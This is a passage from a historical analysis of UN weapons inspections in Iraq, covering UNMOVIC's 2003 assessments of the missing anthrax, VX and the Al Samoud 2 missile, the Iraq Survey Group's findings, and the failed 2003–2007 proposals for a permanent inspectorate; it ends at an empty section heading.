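Blix's staff explained their method in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, a 173-page UNMOVIC working paper dated 6 March 2003. They had updated their earlier review of the archive with newer material, including Iraq's recent declarations, information from its suppliers, inspection reports and foreign intelligence. They identified about 100 unresolved disarmament issues and grouped them into 29 clusters covering missiles, munitions, chemical agents and biological agents.

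For each cluster, UNMOVIC summarised what Iraq had said and what UNSCOM had found, gave its own assessment, and listed what Iraq could do to settle the matter. It listed these steps because Resolution 1284 required Iraq's obligations to be precise, which UNMOVIC took as protecting Iraq from any "moving of the goalposts". But it admitted that describing a gap was usually easier than listing every way to close it.

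The method worked only where Iraq had declared something. Iraq said it had done nothing illegal from 1998 to 2002, so UNMOVIC had no figures to compare for that period and had to look for signs of activity that might never have happened. It had received many reports of underground weapons plants, including one at a Baghdad hospital. When a report gave a precise location, inspectors searched it, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar, and found nothing of special interest. They could not rule out a hidden entrance, or a plant that Iraq had dismantled before they arrived. By 6 March inspectors had found no banned chemical or biological activity from those four years.

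Blix then chose the key remaining tasks from the clusters. France and Germany had asked him to submit them early, hoping to strengthen the case for continuing inspections, according to Dawn's *UNSC ponders over new Blix report* (2003). The tasks, as summarised in MEED's *Blix lists disarmament tasks as US moves towards war* (2003), required Iraq to surrender or explain the following:

| Field | Tasks |
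|---|---|
| Missiles and munitions | 1. Scud missiles and their chemical and biological warheads<br>2. Al Samoud missile technology and any remaining Fahad missiles<br>3. Material for missiles with ranges above 150 km<br>4. Other chemical and biological munitions |
| Spraying | 5. Drones, spray tanks and similar devices |
| Chemical agents | 6. VX<br>7. Mustard<br>8. Sarin |
| Biological agents | 9. Anthrax<br>10. Botulinum toxin<br>11. Undeclared agents, and any work on smallpox |
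| Since 1998 | 12. Any banned weapons, materials or facilities from the years without inspectors |

Blix gave most weight to how dangerous each item would be "should it exist" and did not rank the items by how likely Iraq was to have them. A weapon could therefore be on the list even if UNMOVIC had little reason to think any remained. The list was easy to misread, and MEED, a business magazine, suggested that it would now serve to warn the invading troops of the threats they might face.

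### The missing anthrax

Iraq declared that it had produced 8,445 litres of anthrax spores suspended in liquid. It said it had made almost all of this at Al Hakam in 1990 and none in 1991. After filling bombs and missile warheads, it had about 3,400 litres left, which it said it had destroyed at Al Hakam in July and August 1991.

UNSCOM had tried to check the total by estimating how much Iraq could have made. Iraq's equipment could have produced between 22,000 and 39,000 litres, and the nutrients it had not accounted for would have been enough for 15,000 to 25,000 litres. But these were estimates of capacity, and Iraq may not have used all of it.

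UNMOVIC went about it differently. It had "credible information", from a source it did not disclose, that Iraq's stock of biological agents at the time of the 1991 war was 7,000 litres larger than Iraq had declared. It thought the extra agent was probably all anthrax, and several other pieces of evidence fitted:

- Iraq had planned to convert 12 aircraft fuel tanks to spray a biological agent, probably anthrax. Filling them would have taken more than 24,000 litres, so Iraq had a reason to keep producing.
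- UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any. An Iraqi report for 1990 showed no anthrax production there, so UNMOVIC thought it had probably happened in the first half of January 1991. A senior scientist said that the fermenters had been running then, but could not say what was in them.
- The fermenters at the vaccine plant and Al Hakam could together have made about 7,000 litres in those two weeks.
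- That amount would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract. Iraq said that 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen.

Adding 7,000 litres to the 3,400 that Iraq admitted having left gives 10,400, close to UNMOVIC's estimate that Iraq had stored about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war. UNMOVIC thought it improbable that Iraq had brought the anthrax back to Al Hakam to destroy it that summer, because UN inspectors were already in the country and Iraq was busy removing evidence of a weapons programme from the site. UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed "and may still exist". The spores could still be viable if Iraq had stored them properly.

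This was careful work, but it depended on the undisclosed information and on assumptions about what would have been sensible for Iraq to do. Iraqi officials in a hurry might have risked returning the anthrax to Al Hakam, or dumped it somewhere else and told nobody. UNMOVIC allowed for a version of this by asking Iraq for proof if the anthrax had been destroyed later than Iraq claimed.

Physical evidence supported part of Iraq's account. In early 2003, Iraq dug up the remains of 104 biological bombs. Together with 24 that UNSCOM had excavated earlier, these made up 128 of the 157 bombs Iraq said it had destroyed, according to the Arms Control Association. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) added that anthrax from the dump at Al Hakam matched the strain in the bombs, which was the one Iraq had declared. Iraq had therefore destroyed at least some anthrax where it said it had, but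 the tests could not show how many litres it had poured into the ground twelve years earlier.

### What "unaccounted for" meant

A shortfall like this can appear even when nothing is left, if the estimate of the original stock is too high or Iraq destroyed something without keeping records. In February, Blix warned the Council against assuming that missing items existed, and gave the example of some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that one Iraqi document suggested were unaccounted for.

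Weapons material that had survived might also have become useless. UNSCOM could not account for 39 tonnes of an ingredient for the nerve agent soman. UNMOVIC expected the missing tonnes to have become unusable, because the chemical was corrosive and Iraq had kept other supplies of it in leaking cans. UNMOVIC also thought that any botulinum toxin from before 1991 would no longer be active.

The nerve agent VX was harder to dismiss. Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes and that all of it had degraded quickly. Experts UNSCOM consulted in 1998 thought Iraq might have been able to produce 50 to 100 tonnes. Laboratory tests on fragments of Iraqi warheads gave conflicting results. The first set of tests showed traces of degraded VX, but in the second set only one of three laboratories reported a possible trace of nerve agent. Some experts thought that trace could have come from a detergent.

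In February 2003 Iraq offered to measure the VX it had dumped. UNMOVIC discussed the proposal but replied that the amount in the ground was not the main issue. It wanted to know whether the VX Iraq made in 1990 had been pure and stable enough to store. That mattered more to anyone worried about surviving weapons. But the measurement was one of the few tests Iraq could still carry out, and even a perfect result would have left the issue open. To Iraq, the reply could easily have looked like the kind of shifting requirement that the Council had meant to prevent.

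### The Al Samoud 2

The inspectors were much more successful with the Al Samoud 2 missile, because they had the missile, Iraq's test data and a clear range limit of 150 kilometres, set by Resolution 687. Iraq had built the missile around the engine of the SA-2, an old anti-aircraft missile, and had imported about 380 of these engines without going through the UN's import controls. It declared the missile to UNMOVIC, along with several test flights that had exceeded the limit. The longest had reached 183 kilometres, 22 per cent over the limit.

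Blix relied on expert assessment as well as the test flights. In January he told the Council that the missile might well be illegal, and he asked Iraq to stop testing it. In February missile experts from several countries met UNMOVIC's specialists for two days and agreed unanimously that both versions of the missile could fly further than 150 kilometres. Blix told the Council on 14 February that it was therefore banned. The experts also considered another missile, the Al Fatah, which had reached 161 kilometres in a test. They wanted more data before judging it, and the inspectors left Iraq before UNMOVIC could reach a conclusion.

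Iraq began destroying the Al Samoud 2 missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision on 1 March and soon destroyed nine in one day, according to UN News (2003). By 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2003). But in June Blix said that Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it had declared as deployed. The Arms Control Association also noticed that the UN's figures did not match. The higher total probably included missiles that the Iraqi army had not yet received, since 25 missiles were left on either count.

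The destruction was less complete than these figures suggest, because half of the declared warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact when the inspectors left. Iraq could therefore have built more missiles. UNMOVIC also had unanswered questions about the design. The missile's body was wide enough for two engines side by side, which could have given it a much longer range. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq was trying this, but it found hints of work on an additional booster, which it would have investigated if inspections had continued.

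Still, only about five weeks passed between Blix's warning to the Council and the destruction of the first missile. This dispute was easier to settle than those over anthrax and VX because Iraq had to give up missiles it admitted having, rather than show that something no longer existed.

### UNMOVIC's conclusion in May 2003

UNMOVIC gave its overall conclusion in its thirteenth quarterly report, at the end of May 2003. As Blix told the Council on 5 June, the inspectors had never found "evidence of the continuation or resumption of programmes of weapons of mass destruction". Nor had they found significant quantities of banned items, whether made before or after 1991. Blix excluded the Al Samoud 2 missile from this statement.

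The second part of the conclusion was less favourable to Iraq. The Arms Control Association quoted UNMOVIC as reporting that the long list of unresolved issues "was not shortened either by the inspections or by Iraqi declarations and documentation". Blix said that, without evidence from Iraq, other countries could not be confident that it had ended its old programmes.

Blix also told the Council that UNSCOM had destroyed actual weapons mainly in its early years, and that Iraq had declared most of these or inspectors had found them at declared sites. Neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had made a significant find in the many years since. Either Iraq had destroyed the rest itself or it had hidden them well. He hoped Iraqi witnesses would reveal which, now that they no longer had to fear the regime.

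### The Iraq Survey Group

The first American search for the weapons was poorly organised. In September 2002 the Pentagon had asked former UNSCOM inspectors how to conduct it, and they had recommended an investigation that relied on help from Iraqis. The war planners instead created a military unit to check suspected sites as the invading army captured them. Duelfer recalled in *Finding the Truth* that the unit found no weapons. Other military and CIA teams looked for Iraqi weapons experts without coordinating their work.

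In May 2003 the US government replaced this effort with the Iraq Survey Group, which had about 1,600 people, including support staff, from the United States, Britain and Australia. David Kay, a former IAEA inspector, directed the search until December, when he left Iraq after concluding that there were no stockpiles. Duelfer, the former deputy head of UNSCOM, took over in January 2004.

The group started with a list of more than 500 suspected sites, many of which looters had already reached. Its teams found some activities and materials that Iraq should have declared to the UN, but no stockpiles. Iraqis also came forward with reports of hidden weapons. Almost none of these reports were useful, and many were attempts to earn a reward.

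The group learned more from people and documents. It interviewed hundreds of Iraqis, including many of the regime's senior figures, who were in American custody. US forces captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, and a single FBI agent then talked to him for several hours a day over several months. Hundreds of linguists worked through captured papers at a centre in Qatar. Analysts also used the oil ministry's records to work out how the regime had spent its money.

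The Iraq Survey Group (2004) completed its main report on 30 September, and Duelfer issued addenda in March 2005. According to RFE/RL, the report's main conclusions were that Iraq had no stockpiles before the invasion, that most of its weapons had been gone since 1991, and that Saddam had meant to revive the programmes after sanctions ended. Duelfer told the Senate he could not yet say definitively whether Iraq had moved weapons material abroad before the war. He also could not answer every question about retained stocks, although he judged there were none.

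The evidence about Saddam's intentions was weaker than the evidence about stockpiles. In the opening message of the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), which he wrote for the director of the CIA, Duelfer explained that Saddam often gave no explicit orders and left his officials to guess what he wanted. He argued that investigators should therefore not expect to find written plans, and that the absence of such plans was "not meaningful one way or the other". Saddam was also trying to shape how history would remember him, and his ministers often did not know the truth.

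Duelfer had good reasons for this approach, since Saddam did run Iraq that way. But it meant that a lack of documents could not count against the conclusion. US officials had reasoned similarly about empty sites before the war. Saddam probably did want to keep his options open, but this is a judgement about what he would have done in circumstances that never arose.

### The two searches compared

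| | UNMOVIC | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Period of work in Iraq | Less than four months, November 2002 to March 2003 | About 16 months, May 2003 to September 2004 |
| Staff | More than 250, including about 100 inspectors | About 1,600, including support staff |
| Sites | Prompt access, with Iraqi escorts | Access under military occupation, but amid looting and attacks |
| Witnesses | 14 private interviews | Hundreds of interviews, including with detainees and Saddam Hussein |
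| Documents | Mostly what Iraq chose to provide, plus UNSCOM's archive | Thousands of boxes of captured papers |
| Weapons | No stockpiles; some empty chemical munitions and the Al Samoud 2 | No stockpiles; some undeclared materials and activities |
| Older gaps | List not shortened | Most weapons judged to have gone in 1991 |

The Survey Group had several times as many people as UNMOVIC and about four times as long, and it reached the same conclusion about stockpiles. It could say more about why there were none, mainly because it could question the people who had made the decisions, whereas UNMOVIC's witnesses still had to fear the government.

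The Survey Group had difficulties that UNMOVIC had not faced. Many weapons technicians avoided the group after American officials suggested in public that technicians might be put on trial. As the insurgency grew, others feared reprisals for talking to it. Duelfer also complained that few of his analysts knew Iraq well and that many left soon after they began to understand their subject.

Some of the Survey Group's best analysts were former UN inspectors. The head of the missile team had spent years inspecting Iraq's missile programme for the UN and could quickly tell when a detainee was lying. Duelfer also wrote that American intelligence agencies had come to depend on the UN's information in the 1990s and had not developed enough sources of their own to replace it. Because the Survey Group relied on some of the inspectors' people and knowledge, it was not a completely independent check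 on them.

The UN inspectors got little in return. By November 2003 UNMOVIC had seen only the public statement about the Survey Group's interim findings, not the full report or its evidence. Its staff knew most of the subjects but could not assess the claims properly. The only way to compare the Survey Group's new evidence with the UN's archive during the investigation was therefore through the former inspectors who worked for the Group.

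### Whether the inspectors were vindicated

After the Survey Group reported, many people concluded that the UN inspectors had been right. There was a good case for this view on the question that mattered most in March 2003, because UNMOVIC had found no active programme and there was none on any large scale. UNMOVIC had also refused to treat missing records as evidence of weapons, whereas American intelligence agencies had concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

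But UNMOVIC did not say before the war that Iraq had disarmed. Less than two weeks before the invasion, it wrote that 10,000 litres of anthrax had probably escaped destruction, and that it could not rule out some remaining VX capability. If Duelfer was right that no stocks survived, UNMOVIC was too suspicious about the anthrax, although it may have been right to disbelieve Iraq's account of when and where the anthrax was destroyed. A government that read the March paper could reasonably have thought that Iraq was still hiding something, but the paper gave it no grounds to claim that UNMOVIC had found it.

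The inspectors' finding was also less certain in March 2003 than it looked afterwards. UNMOVIC acknowledged that a search of less than four months could have missed a small or well-hidden stock. The Survey Group's later work made a missed stock much less likely, but nobody had that evidence when the Council was deciding. The inspectors were right to report both what they had found and how much they did not know.

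A broader claim is that inspections helped disarm Iraq in the first place. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* said they helped persuade Saddam to get rid of the evidence of his weapons. In the Compendium, UNMOVIC argued that monitoring also stopped Iraq from restarting banned weapons work. It cited interviews with Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis, and noted that Iraq had worked on banned missiles in 1992 and 1993, stopped once monitoring was fully operational, and resumed only after the inspectors left.

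The missile evidence supports this argument, because Iraq's behaviour changed when the inspectors came and went. The chemical and biological evidence is harder to interpret. Iraq went four years without inspectors and still did not resume large-scale production, so something else must have restrained it too. Sanctions are the most likely explanation, since Duelfer concluded from the oil records that escaping them was Saddam's highest priority. UNMOVIC was also assessing its own work and UNSCOM's, so its verdict warrants some caution.

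### Proving a negative

UNMOVIC concluded in the Compendium that requiring a country to prove a negative was "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Iraq had made the problem much worse by lying early on and destroying weapons in secret, so even its later true statements did little to convince the inspectors. UNMOVIC contrasted this with South Africa and Libya, which had admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to verify that they had ended.

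Saddam may also have had a reason not to prove that he was unarmed. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer said that Saddam wanted the world to believe Iraq had more weapons capability than it did. Saddam's advisers credited such weapons with helping Iraq in its war with Iran. If Duelfer was right, full disclosure might have satisfied the inspectors but would also have revealed Iraq's weakness to Iran, and no request for documents could have resolved that conflict.

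In its March 2003 paper, UNMOVIC had suggested that where Iraq could not settle a question about the past, the reinforced monitoring system might provide some "compensation and confidence". For example, inspectors could still watch the fermenters that might produce more anthrax, even if they could not establish what had happened to every litre in 1991. The Council would have had to accept some permanent uncertainty. Several of the old questions were still open when UNMOVIC closed in 2007.

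Some people concluded more simply that Iraq cooperated only when threatened with force. UNMOVIC partly agreed, writing in the Compendium that inspections had depended on military, political and economic pressure, especially from the Council's permanent members, and that even limited success had not been assured without it. Iraq had admitted the inspectors only under threat of invasion, and it destroyed the Al Samoud 2 missiles while foreign troops were gathering near its borders.

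But the threat of force helped the inspectors only until it was carried out. The bombing of December 1998 ended UNSCOM's inspections, and the invasion ended UNMOVIC's. Military pressure got the inspectors into the country and helped to get rid of missiles that Iraq admitted having. It did much less to settle what had happened to the anthrax and VX, and it could not recover records that Iraq had already destroyed.

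## Four years without access, and the proposals for a permanent body, 2003–2007

The invasion ended UNMOVIC's inspections but not its mandate, which only the Security Council could withdraw. For four years UNMOVIC kept 50 to 60 people in New York, watched Iraq by satellite and wrote a history of Iraq's weapons programmes, while the United States refused to let its inspectors return. Several governments and arms control experts tried unsuccessfully to turn UNMOVIC into a permanent inspectorate.

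### What London wanted

About six weeks before the invasion, British officials began discussing what role UNMOVIC would have after a war. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *The search for WMD* (2016), defence officials told a meeting on 4 February 2003 that the Americans planned to deal with Iraq's weapons by themselves over several years, with no role for the UN. Those at the meeting saw little chance of changing this. A briefing for Geoff Hoon, the Defence Secretary, complained of the Pentagon's "hang-ups about the UN" and proposed that Britain should help with the search only if there was some guarantee of impartiality and UNMOVIC and the IAEA could take part once Iraq was stable.

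London's practical reason for this was that many people would suspect British and American troops of planting any weapons they found. Jack Crouch, a senior Pentagon official, accepted the point when Hoon visited Washington on 12 February, and agreed that UNMOVIC and the IAEA should help to verify any finds. Britain's war aims, published on 20 March, included working with both bodies among the priorities for the period after the fighting.

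By mid-April the Americans were much less willing. Tony Brenton, then the senior British diplomat in Washington, discussed UNMOVIC with John Bolton, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control. Brenton reported that Britain should not expect the United States to accept any role for UNMOVIC in the short term, and that it would want reforms before considering a later role. The Americans did not want UNMOVIC's inspectors to handle intelligence about other countries, especially about the networks that bought and financed weapons technology. Brenton thought this argument clearly had force and that Britain would need a good answer to it.

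The Foreign Office replied that it knew of no other body with enough credibility to confirm a discovery. It wanted to restructure UNMOVIC and replace Blix, whose contract ended in June, but keep its mandate unchanged. It thought reopening the mandate would give other Council members a chance to cause difficulties, and that it would look odd for Britain to rewrite the resolutions it had just gone to war to uphold. It also expected that destroying any weapons troops found would be slow, dangerous and expensive, and was happy for UNMOVIC to do it.

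On 22 April Bolton told Greenstock, the British ambassador to the UN, that the question should stay "on the backburner", because UNMOVIC would become less of a problem as the coalition made discoveries. Greenstock said Britain would not force the issue. When the Council discussed UNMOVIC the same day, Blix accepted that civilian inspectors could not yet work in Iraq. He offered to check the coalition's findings, supervise the destruction of weapons and carry out long-term monitoring later. Almost every member thought UNMOVIC needed to return, but none pressed the United States hard. Negroponte, the American ambassador, did not mention UNMOVIC.

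Both governments were planning for the discovery of weapons, but they found none. Britain had wanted UNMOVIC mainly to authenticate any weapons found, so it lost its main reason for involving the inspectors. UNMOVIC could still have certified that Iraq had no weapons, but this was presumably less attractive to the two governments that had invaded.

### Resolution 1483

On 9 May the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution to end the sanctions on Iraq. Several Council members objected to lifting them for good before UN inspectors had certified that Iraq was disarmed, as earlier resolutions required. US Secretary of State Powell refused to compromise. Russia and others saw a role for UNMOVIC, but Powell answered in Moscow on 15 May, "We believe that that may not be the case any longer," as quoted in the Acronym Institute's *Search For WMD In Iraq Fuels Crisis Of Credibility Over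 Pre-War Claims* (2003).

The Council adopted the text on 22 May as Resolution 1483, after revisions that gave the UN a larger part in rebuilding Iraq. Fourteen members voted in favour and Syria was absent, according to the Acronym Institute's *End of the Sanctions Era* (2003). The Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, lifted the trade sanctions and gave the Secretary-General six months to close the oil-for-food programme, which had paid for UNMOVIC.

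In paragraph 11, the Council reaffirmed that Iraq had to meet its disarmament obligations and encouraged the two occupying powers to keep it informed of their search for weapons. It underlined its "intention" to revisit the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA, but it set no date and did not tell the occupying powers to admit any inspectors.

Governments that wanted UNMOVIC back could find some comfort in this. Lavrov told the Council that the resolution confirmed the need to settle the question of Iraq's weapons under the existing mandates. Greenstock still saw a role for UNMOVIC in confirming Iraq's disarmament, and perhaps in monitoring afterwards. But by lifting sanctions, the Council had just given up its best means of insisting on either. In April most members had pointed out that lifting sanctions was linked to UNMOVIC's return, and once sanctions were gone, the United States no longer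 needed anything from UNMOVIC.

UNMOVIC still formally had the right to go anywhere in Iraq. But the Council had imposed the duty to admit inspectors on Iraq's government, which no longer existed, and the armies that now controlled the country included those of two permanent members of the Council.

The IAEA got slightly more access than UNMOVIC, which was not allowed even a limited visit. Looters had broken into the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, which held 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and several tonnes of other uranium. After repeated requests from ElBaradei, the United States let an IAEA team visit the site to work out what was missing. It limited the scope of the visit, reportedly to avoid any appearance that UN inspections had resumed.

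Blix left at the end of June 2003, and Demetrius Perricos took over as acting Executive Chairman, a title he still held four years later.

### Watching from a distance

UNMOVIC's best remaining source of information about Iraq was commercial satellite imagery. Its analysts compared new pictures of a site with what inspectors had recorded there before the war. UNMOVIC's *Nineteenth quarterly report* (2004) describes one such comparison at Al Qaa Qaa, a complex of about 30 square kilometres that made explosives and missile propellant. A picture from November 2003 showed more than a third of the 1,100 buildings in ruins, including every building at the chemical stores. Inspectors had made a full inventory of the stores in December 2002, so UNMOVIC knew that they had contained 23 tonnes of magnesium powder and other materials that burn fiercely. The damage looked like the result of an intense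 fire, and UNMOVIC inferred that most of the chemicals might have burned rather than been taken. It did not know what had become of about 800 pieces of chemical equipment.

At Muthanna, once Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, the same method was less reliable. UNSCOM had sealed two bunkers there in the 1990s, one of which held hundreds of damaged Iraqi rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin. UNMOVIC's analysts saw no change around the bunkers up to May 2004. The Iraq Survey Group then reported that intruders had breached every sealed structure on the site. Either the breaches happened after May or the satellite pictures had not shown them.

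The Survey Group had access to Muthanna, but looting had been so extensive that it could not tell whether equipment had disappeared before or after the invasion. Without access, UNMOVIC could still tell from its records that the bunkers had been breached after its inspectors' visit in December 2002, when they were intact and under guard.

In March 2005 UNMOVIC reported that looters or demolition crews had stripped or razed about 90 of the 353 sites in Iraq with dual-use equipment, according to UN News' *90 Iraqi dual-use sites looted or razed* (2005). By June it had identified 109 sites with missing material, according to Associated Press' *U.N.: Weapons Equipment Missing in Iraq* (2005).

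Satellite images could show that a building was empty but not where its contents had gone. Some of the contents went for scrap. The Arms Control Association reported that 130,000 tonnes of scrap metal passed through Jordan alone between June 2003 and June 2004, and UNMOVIC heard that dealers were also exporting good industrial equipment. IAEA experts had photographed a scrapyard in Rotterdam, and UNMOVIC recognised SA-2 engines in the photographs, of the kind used in the Al Samoud 2 missile. In June 2004 it found 20 more in Jordanian scrapyards, and the Jordanian authorities later found another three. The Jordanian and Dutch governments destroyed the engines that autumn while an UNMOVIC inspector watched.

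This was a success, but a small one, because the two countries destroyed only 45 engines, about 12 per cent of those Iraq had imported. UNMOVIC had tagged thousands of other items, including fermenters. Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told RFE/RL in October 2004 that UNMOVIC had "a snapshot" of Iraq from March 2003, and that the snapshot was losing value as people kept wrecking the sites.

### Keeping an inspectorate ready

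UNMOVIC still had to submit its quarterly reports and stay ready to return to Iraq. Its professional staff in New York numbered 51 throughout 2004. Findlay, writing for the Arms Control Association after the Iraq Survey Group had finished, put the headquarters staff at 60 and the annual budget at about $12 million. The staff figures may differ because UNMOVIC's own count covered only professional grades. About ten Iraqi employees looked after its offices and laboratories in Baghdad, and an office in Cyprus stored the equipment UNMOVIC had brought out of Iraq.

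The roster of outside experts stayed large, with 350 members in November 2003 and 383 by the time of Findlay's article, 33 of whom worked at headquarters. UNMOVIC also renewed its contracts with 11 laboratories. In *International Verification of WMD Proliferation* (2007), Ron Cleminson, a Canadian verification expert and one of UNMOVIC's commissioners, counted 38 training courses, hosted by 22 countries, since UNMOVIC's creation. Some of these courses took place before the inspections.

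Much of the later training was advanced. In early 2004, biological experts from the roster spent two weeks in Swindon, England, and their training included a practice inspection of a working facility. That October, 16 experts from 15 countries studied biotechnology in Brazil. UNMOVIC also built a copy of its Baghdad computer system in New York so that trainees could practise inspections and search for documents as they would in the field.

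The permanent staff in New York were harder to keep. Unlike the roster members, who had other jobs, they had to decide whether to stay in an organisation with no inspections to carry out and no date for resuming them. Findlay calculated that their number had fallen by about 10 per cent since the inspections ended. UNMOVIC's *Sixteenth quarterly report* (2004) records that members of the College of Commissioners worried about further resignations in February 2004. It also records a warning that experts, "once dispersed, were difficult to reassemble at short notice".

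UNMOVIC also revised its plan for monitoring Iraq. The plan's lists of equipment dated from 1995, and some items on them were no longer worth watching. UNMOVIC wanted to concentrate on "choke points", the stages of production that a weapons maker could not easily avoid. In November 2004 it brought in a panel of outside experts to review the biological list. It also intended to examine how monitoring should deal with quantities that were too small to matter to an army but might interest terrorists. UNMOVIC needed the Council's permission to use the plan and never received it.

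### How UNMOVIC wrote the Compendium

The largest project of these years was the Compendium, UNMOVIC's history of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. In the foreword, UNMOVIC dated the project's start to late 2004, but it had already described the project as a major effort in its February 2004 report. Inspectors and analysts searched the archives together, using Iraq's declarations, inspection reports, interviews, video recordings and overhead photographs. They put their own judgements in separate boxes so that readers could distinguish them from Iraq's account.

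UNMOVIC wanted the history to be useful outside Iraq. It examined, for example, how a small laboratory that Iraq set up in the early 1970s, supposedly for defence against chemical attack, trained the people who later made chemical weapons. It also traced the front companies and cover stories that Iraq used to buy equipment, and looked for signs that might help inspectors recognise a similar programme elsewhere.

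UNMOVIC expected a complete draft of the Compendium by March 2005. It published a summary in June 2006 and the full version only on 27 June 2007, days before the Council closed UNMOVIC. Removing technical details that could have helped someone make weapons caused part of the delay. Most of the documents the Compendium cites remained secret, so outsiders could not check them.

The American findings were of limited help to UNMOVIC. In February 2004, UNMOVIC reported that the Iraq Survey Group had given it no official information and had not asked for any. Duelfer visited UNMOVIC that October, two days after publishing his report, to explain his methods, but he did not hand over interview records or the details of site visits. UNMOVIC noticed that the report relied heavily on the UN's work for its history of the weapons programmes, and that it often gave no evidence for its judgements about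 Iraq's intentions.

### Findlay's three possible homes

In *Preserving UNMOVIC*, Findlay (2004) described the organisation as "in limbo" and warned that it might waste away as its best people left. He thought its skills could go to the UN Secretariat, stay in an adapted UNMOVIC or pass to a new agency.

If UNMOVIC's inspectors had moved to the Secretariat, they would have joined the Department for Disarmament Affairs, the smallest and worst-funded department in the UN. It mostly provided information and conference services, so the inspectors would have given it practical work for the first time. The department also kept a list of experts whom the Secretary-General could send to investigate reported uses of chemical or biological weapons, and UNMOVIC's biologists could have strengthened those teams.

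Findlay saw several problems with this option. The IAEA might hesitate to share sensitive information with a department that had no experience of protecting it. Some governments might object to the Secretariat verifying missiles, because no treaty limited them and the 150-kilometre limit applied only to Iraq. The Secretary-General would also have to decide whom to investigate, and could lose the trust of powerful governments, as Dag Hammarskjöld had over the UN's operation in the Congo in the 1960s.

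Findlay's most serious objection was that developing countries might cut the inspectors' funds, either because they expected to be inspected themselves or because they had more urgent needs. They could do this because the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, controls the Secretariat's budget through its finance committees.

Findlay preferred to adapt UNMOVIC. Its name did not mention Iraq, and he thought its divisions, chairman and College would suit a wider role. The Council would amend UNMOVIC's mandate to cover whichever cases the Council chose. UNMOVIC would keep its experts on biological weapons and missiles, and work with the IAEA on nuclear matters and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) on chemical ones. This option would preserve UNMOVIC's independence from the Secretariat, but it would need a Council resolution that the United States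 would not veto.

Findlay had less to say about a new agency, because it would raise most of the same questions. It might have been more acceptable to governments that disliked UNMOVIC, but they would still have had to agree on its powers and funding. In his later article for the Arms Control Association, he nevertheless argued for passing all of UNMOVIC's capabilities to a new permanent body. He added that this body could brief the Council's non-permanent members, who often had no weapons experts of their own.

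### Other designs

*Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg 2004) gave the most detailed account of what a permanent commission would do. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, an American scientist who chaired a working group on biological and chemical weapons, wanted it to carry out both compulsory inspections on the Council's orders and less confrontational ones. For instance, a government accused of making weapons could invite inspectors to clear its name, and the Secretary-General could approve the visit without a Council vote. After an accident or attack, the commission's experts could measure contamination and advise rescue workers.

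Rosenberg thought this would need only 30 to 35 inspectors and technical experts and fewer than 20 other staff, with the roster supplying everyone else. According to Findlay, Cleminson had proposed a core staff of 276. Findlay doubted that governments would pay for a large organisation in the long term. The gap shows how little agreement there was about what the body would do between crises.

In a later proposal published by SIPRI, Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, called for a permanent subsidiary body of the Council. It would investigate weapons and their production but leave the routine checking of nuclear material to the IAEA. It could also warn the Council about a threat without waiting for instructions.

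| Proposal | Answerable to | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Findlay | Security Council | A small core, with a roster |
| Rosenberg | Preferably the Security Council | 30–35 inspectors and technical experts, fewer than 20 others |
| Cleminson | Security Council | 276 |
| Ekeus | Security Council | Weapons analysts at headquarters, with a roster |
| Blix's commission on weapons of mass destruction, 2006 | Security Council or Secretary-General | A specialist unit, with a roster |

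Rosenberg acknowledged several unsolved problems. If the commission answered to the Council, each permanent member could use its veto to protect itself and its allies. She doubted that putting it under the Secretary-General would help, since no Secretary-General was likely to order an inspection without the Council's approval. France had pointed out that training inspectors from many countries might spread knowledge of how to make weapons. Iraq had admitted UNMOVIC when an army was gathering on its borders, and it was unclear what a permanent inspectorate could do if a country refused to let it in.

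She also claimed that UNMOVIC's experience gave confidence that a standing inspectorate could stay effective even if the Council rarely used it. The roster and its regular training support this claim. The resignations at headquarters are evidence against it, although a permanent body could at least have offered its staff secure jobs.

Cleminson argued that there was already work to do. In 2006 the Council had demanded that North Korea abandon its weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles, and had restricted supplies for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. UNMOVIC had experts on missiles and on trade in dual-use goods. He estimated that UN inspections in Iraq had cost almost $1 billion over 15 years, and thought it wasteful to lose the resulting skills. Cleminson was defending an organisation he had helped to guide, but he was right that no other UN body verified missiles.

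### Who wanted a permanent body

France and Sweden led the early campaign behind the scenes, and Britain joined them. In 2003 the European Union decided to look for ways to keep UNMOVIC's expertise, particularly on biological weapons and missiles. Canada told the UN in May 2005 that such capacities were very difficult to build quickly and that governments should be careful about abandoning them. In June the German parliament passed a resolution supporting a standby inspectorate. Japan was also sympathetic. Russia wanted UNMOVIC to give a final judgement on Iraq and was open to using its expertise afterwards.

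The United States was the main opponent of a permanent body. In early 2004, according to Rosenberg, it would not discuss one until it had finished its own search for Iraq's weapons. That was a defensible reason to wait, but the American position did not improve after Duelfer completed the search. By the time of Findlay's later article, the United States wanted simply to wind UNMOVIC down.

The Herald reported speculation that UNMOVIC's impartiality before the war had helped to seal its fate. British officials noted in April 2003 that Americans had spoken harshly about Blix and ElBaradei in private, so resentment may have played a part. But the officials also thought that Washington might accept the inspectors again if they were reorganised and Blix left. Blix left two months later and the United States still kept UNMOVIC out, so personal dislike of him cannot be the whole explanation. The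 worry about intelligence would have applied under any chairman.

### Why the proposals failed

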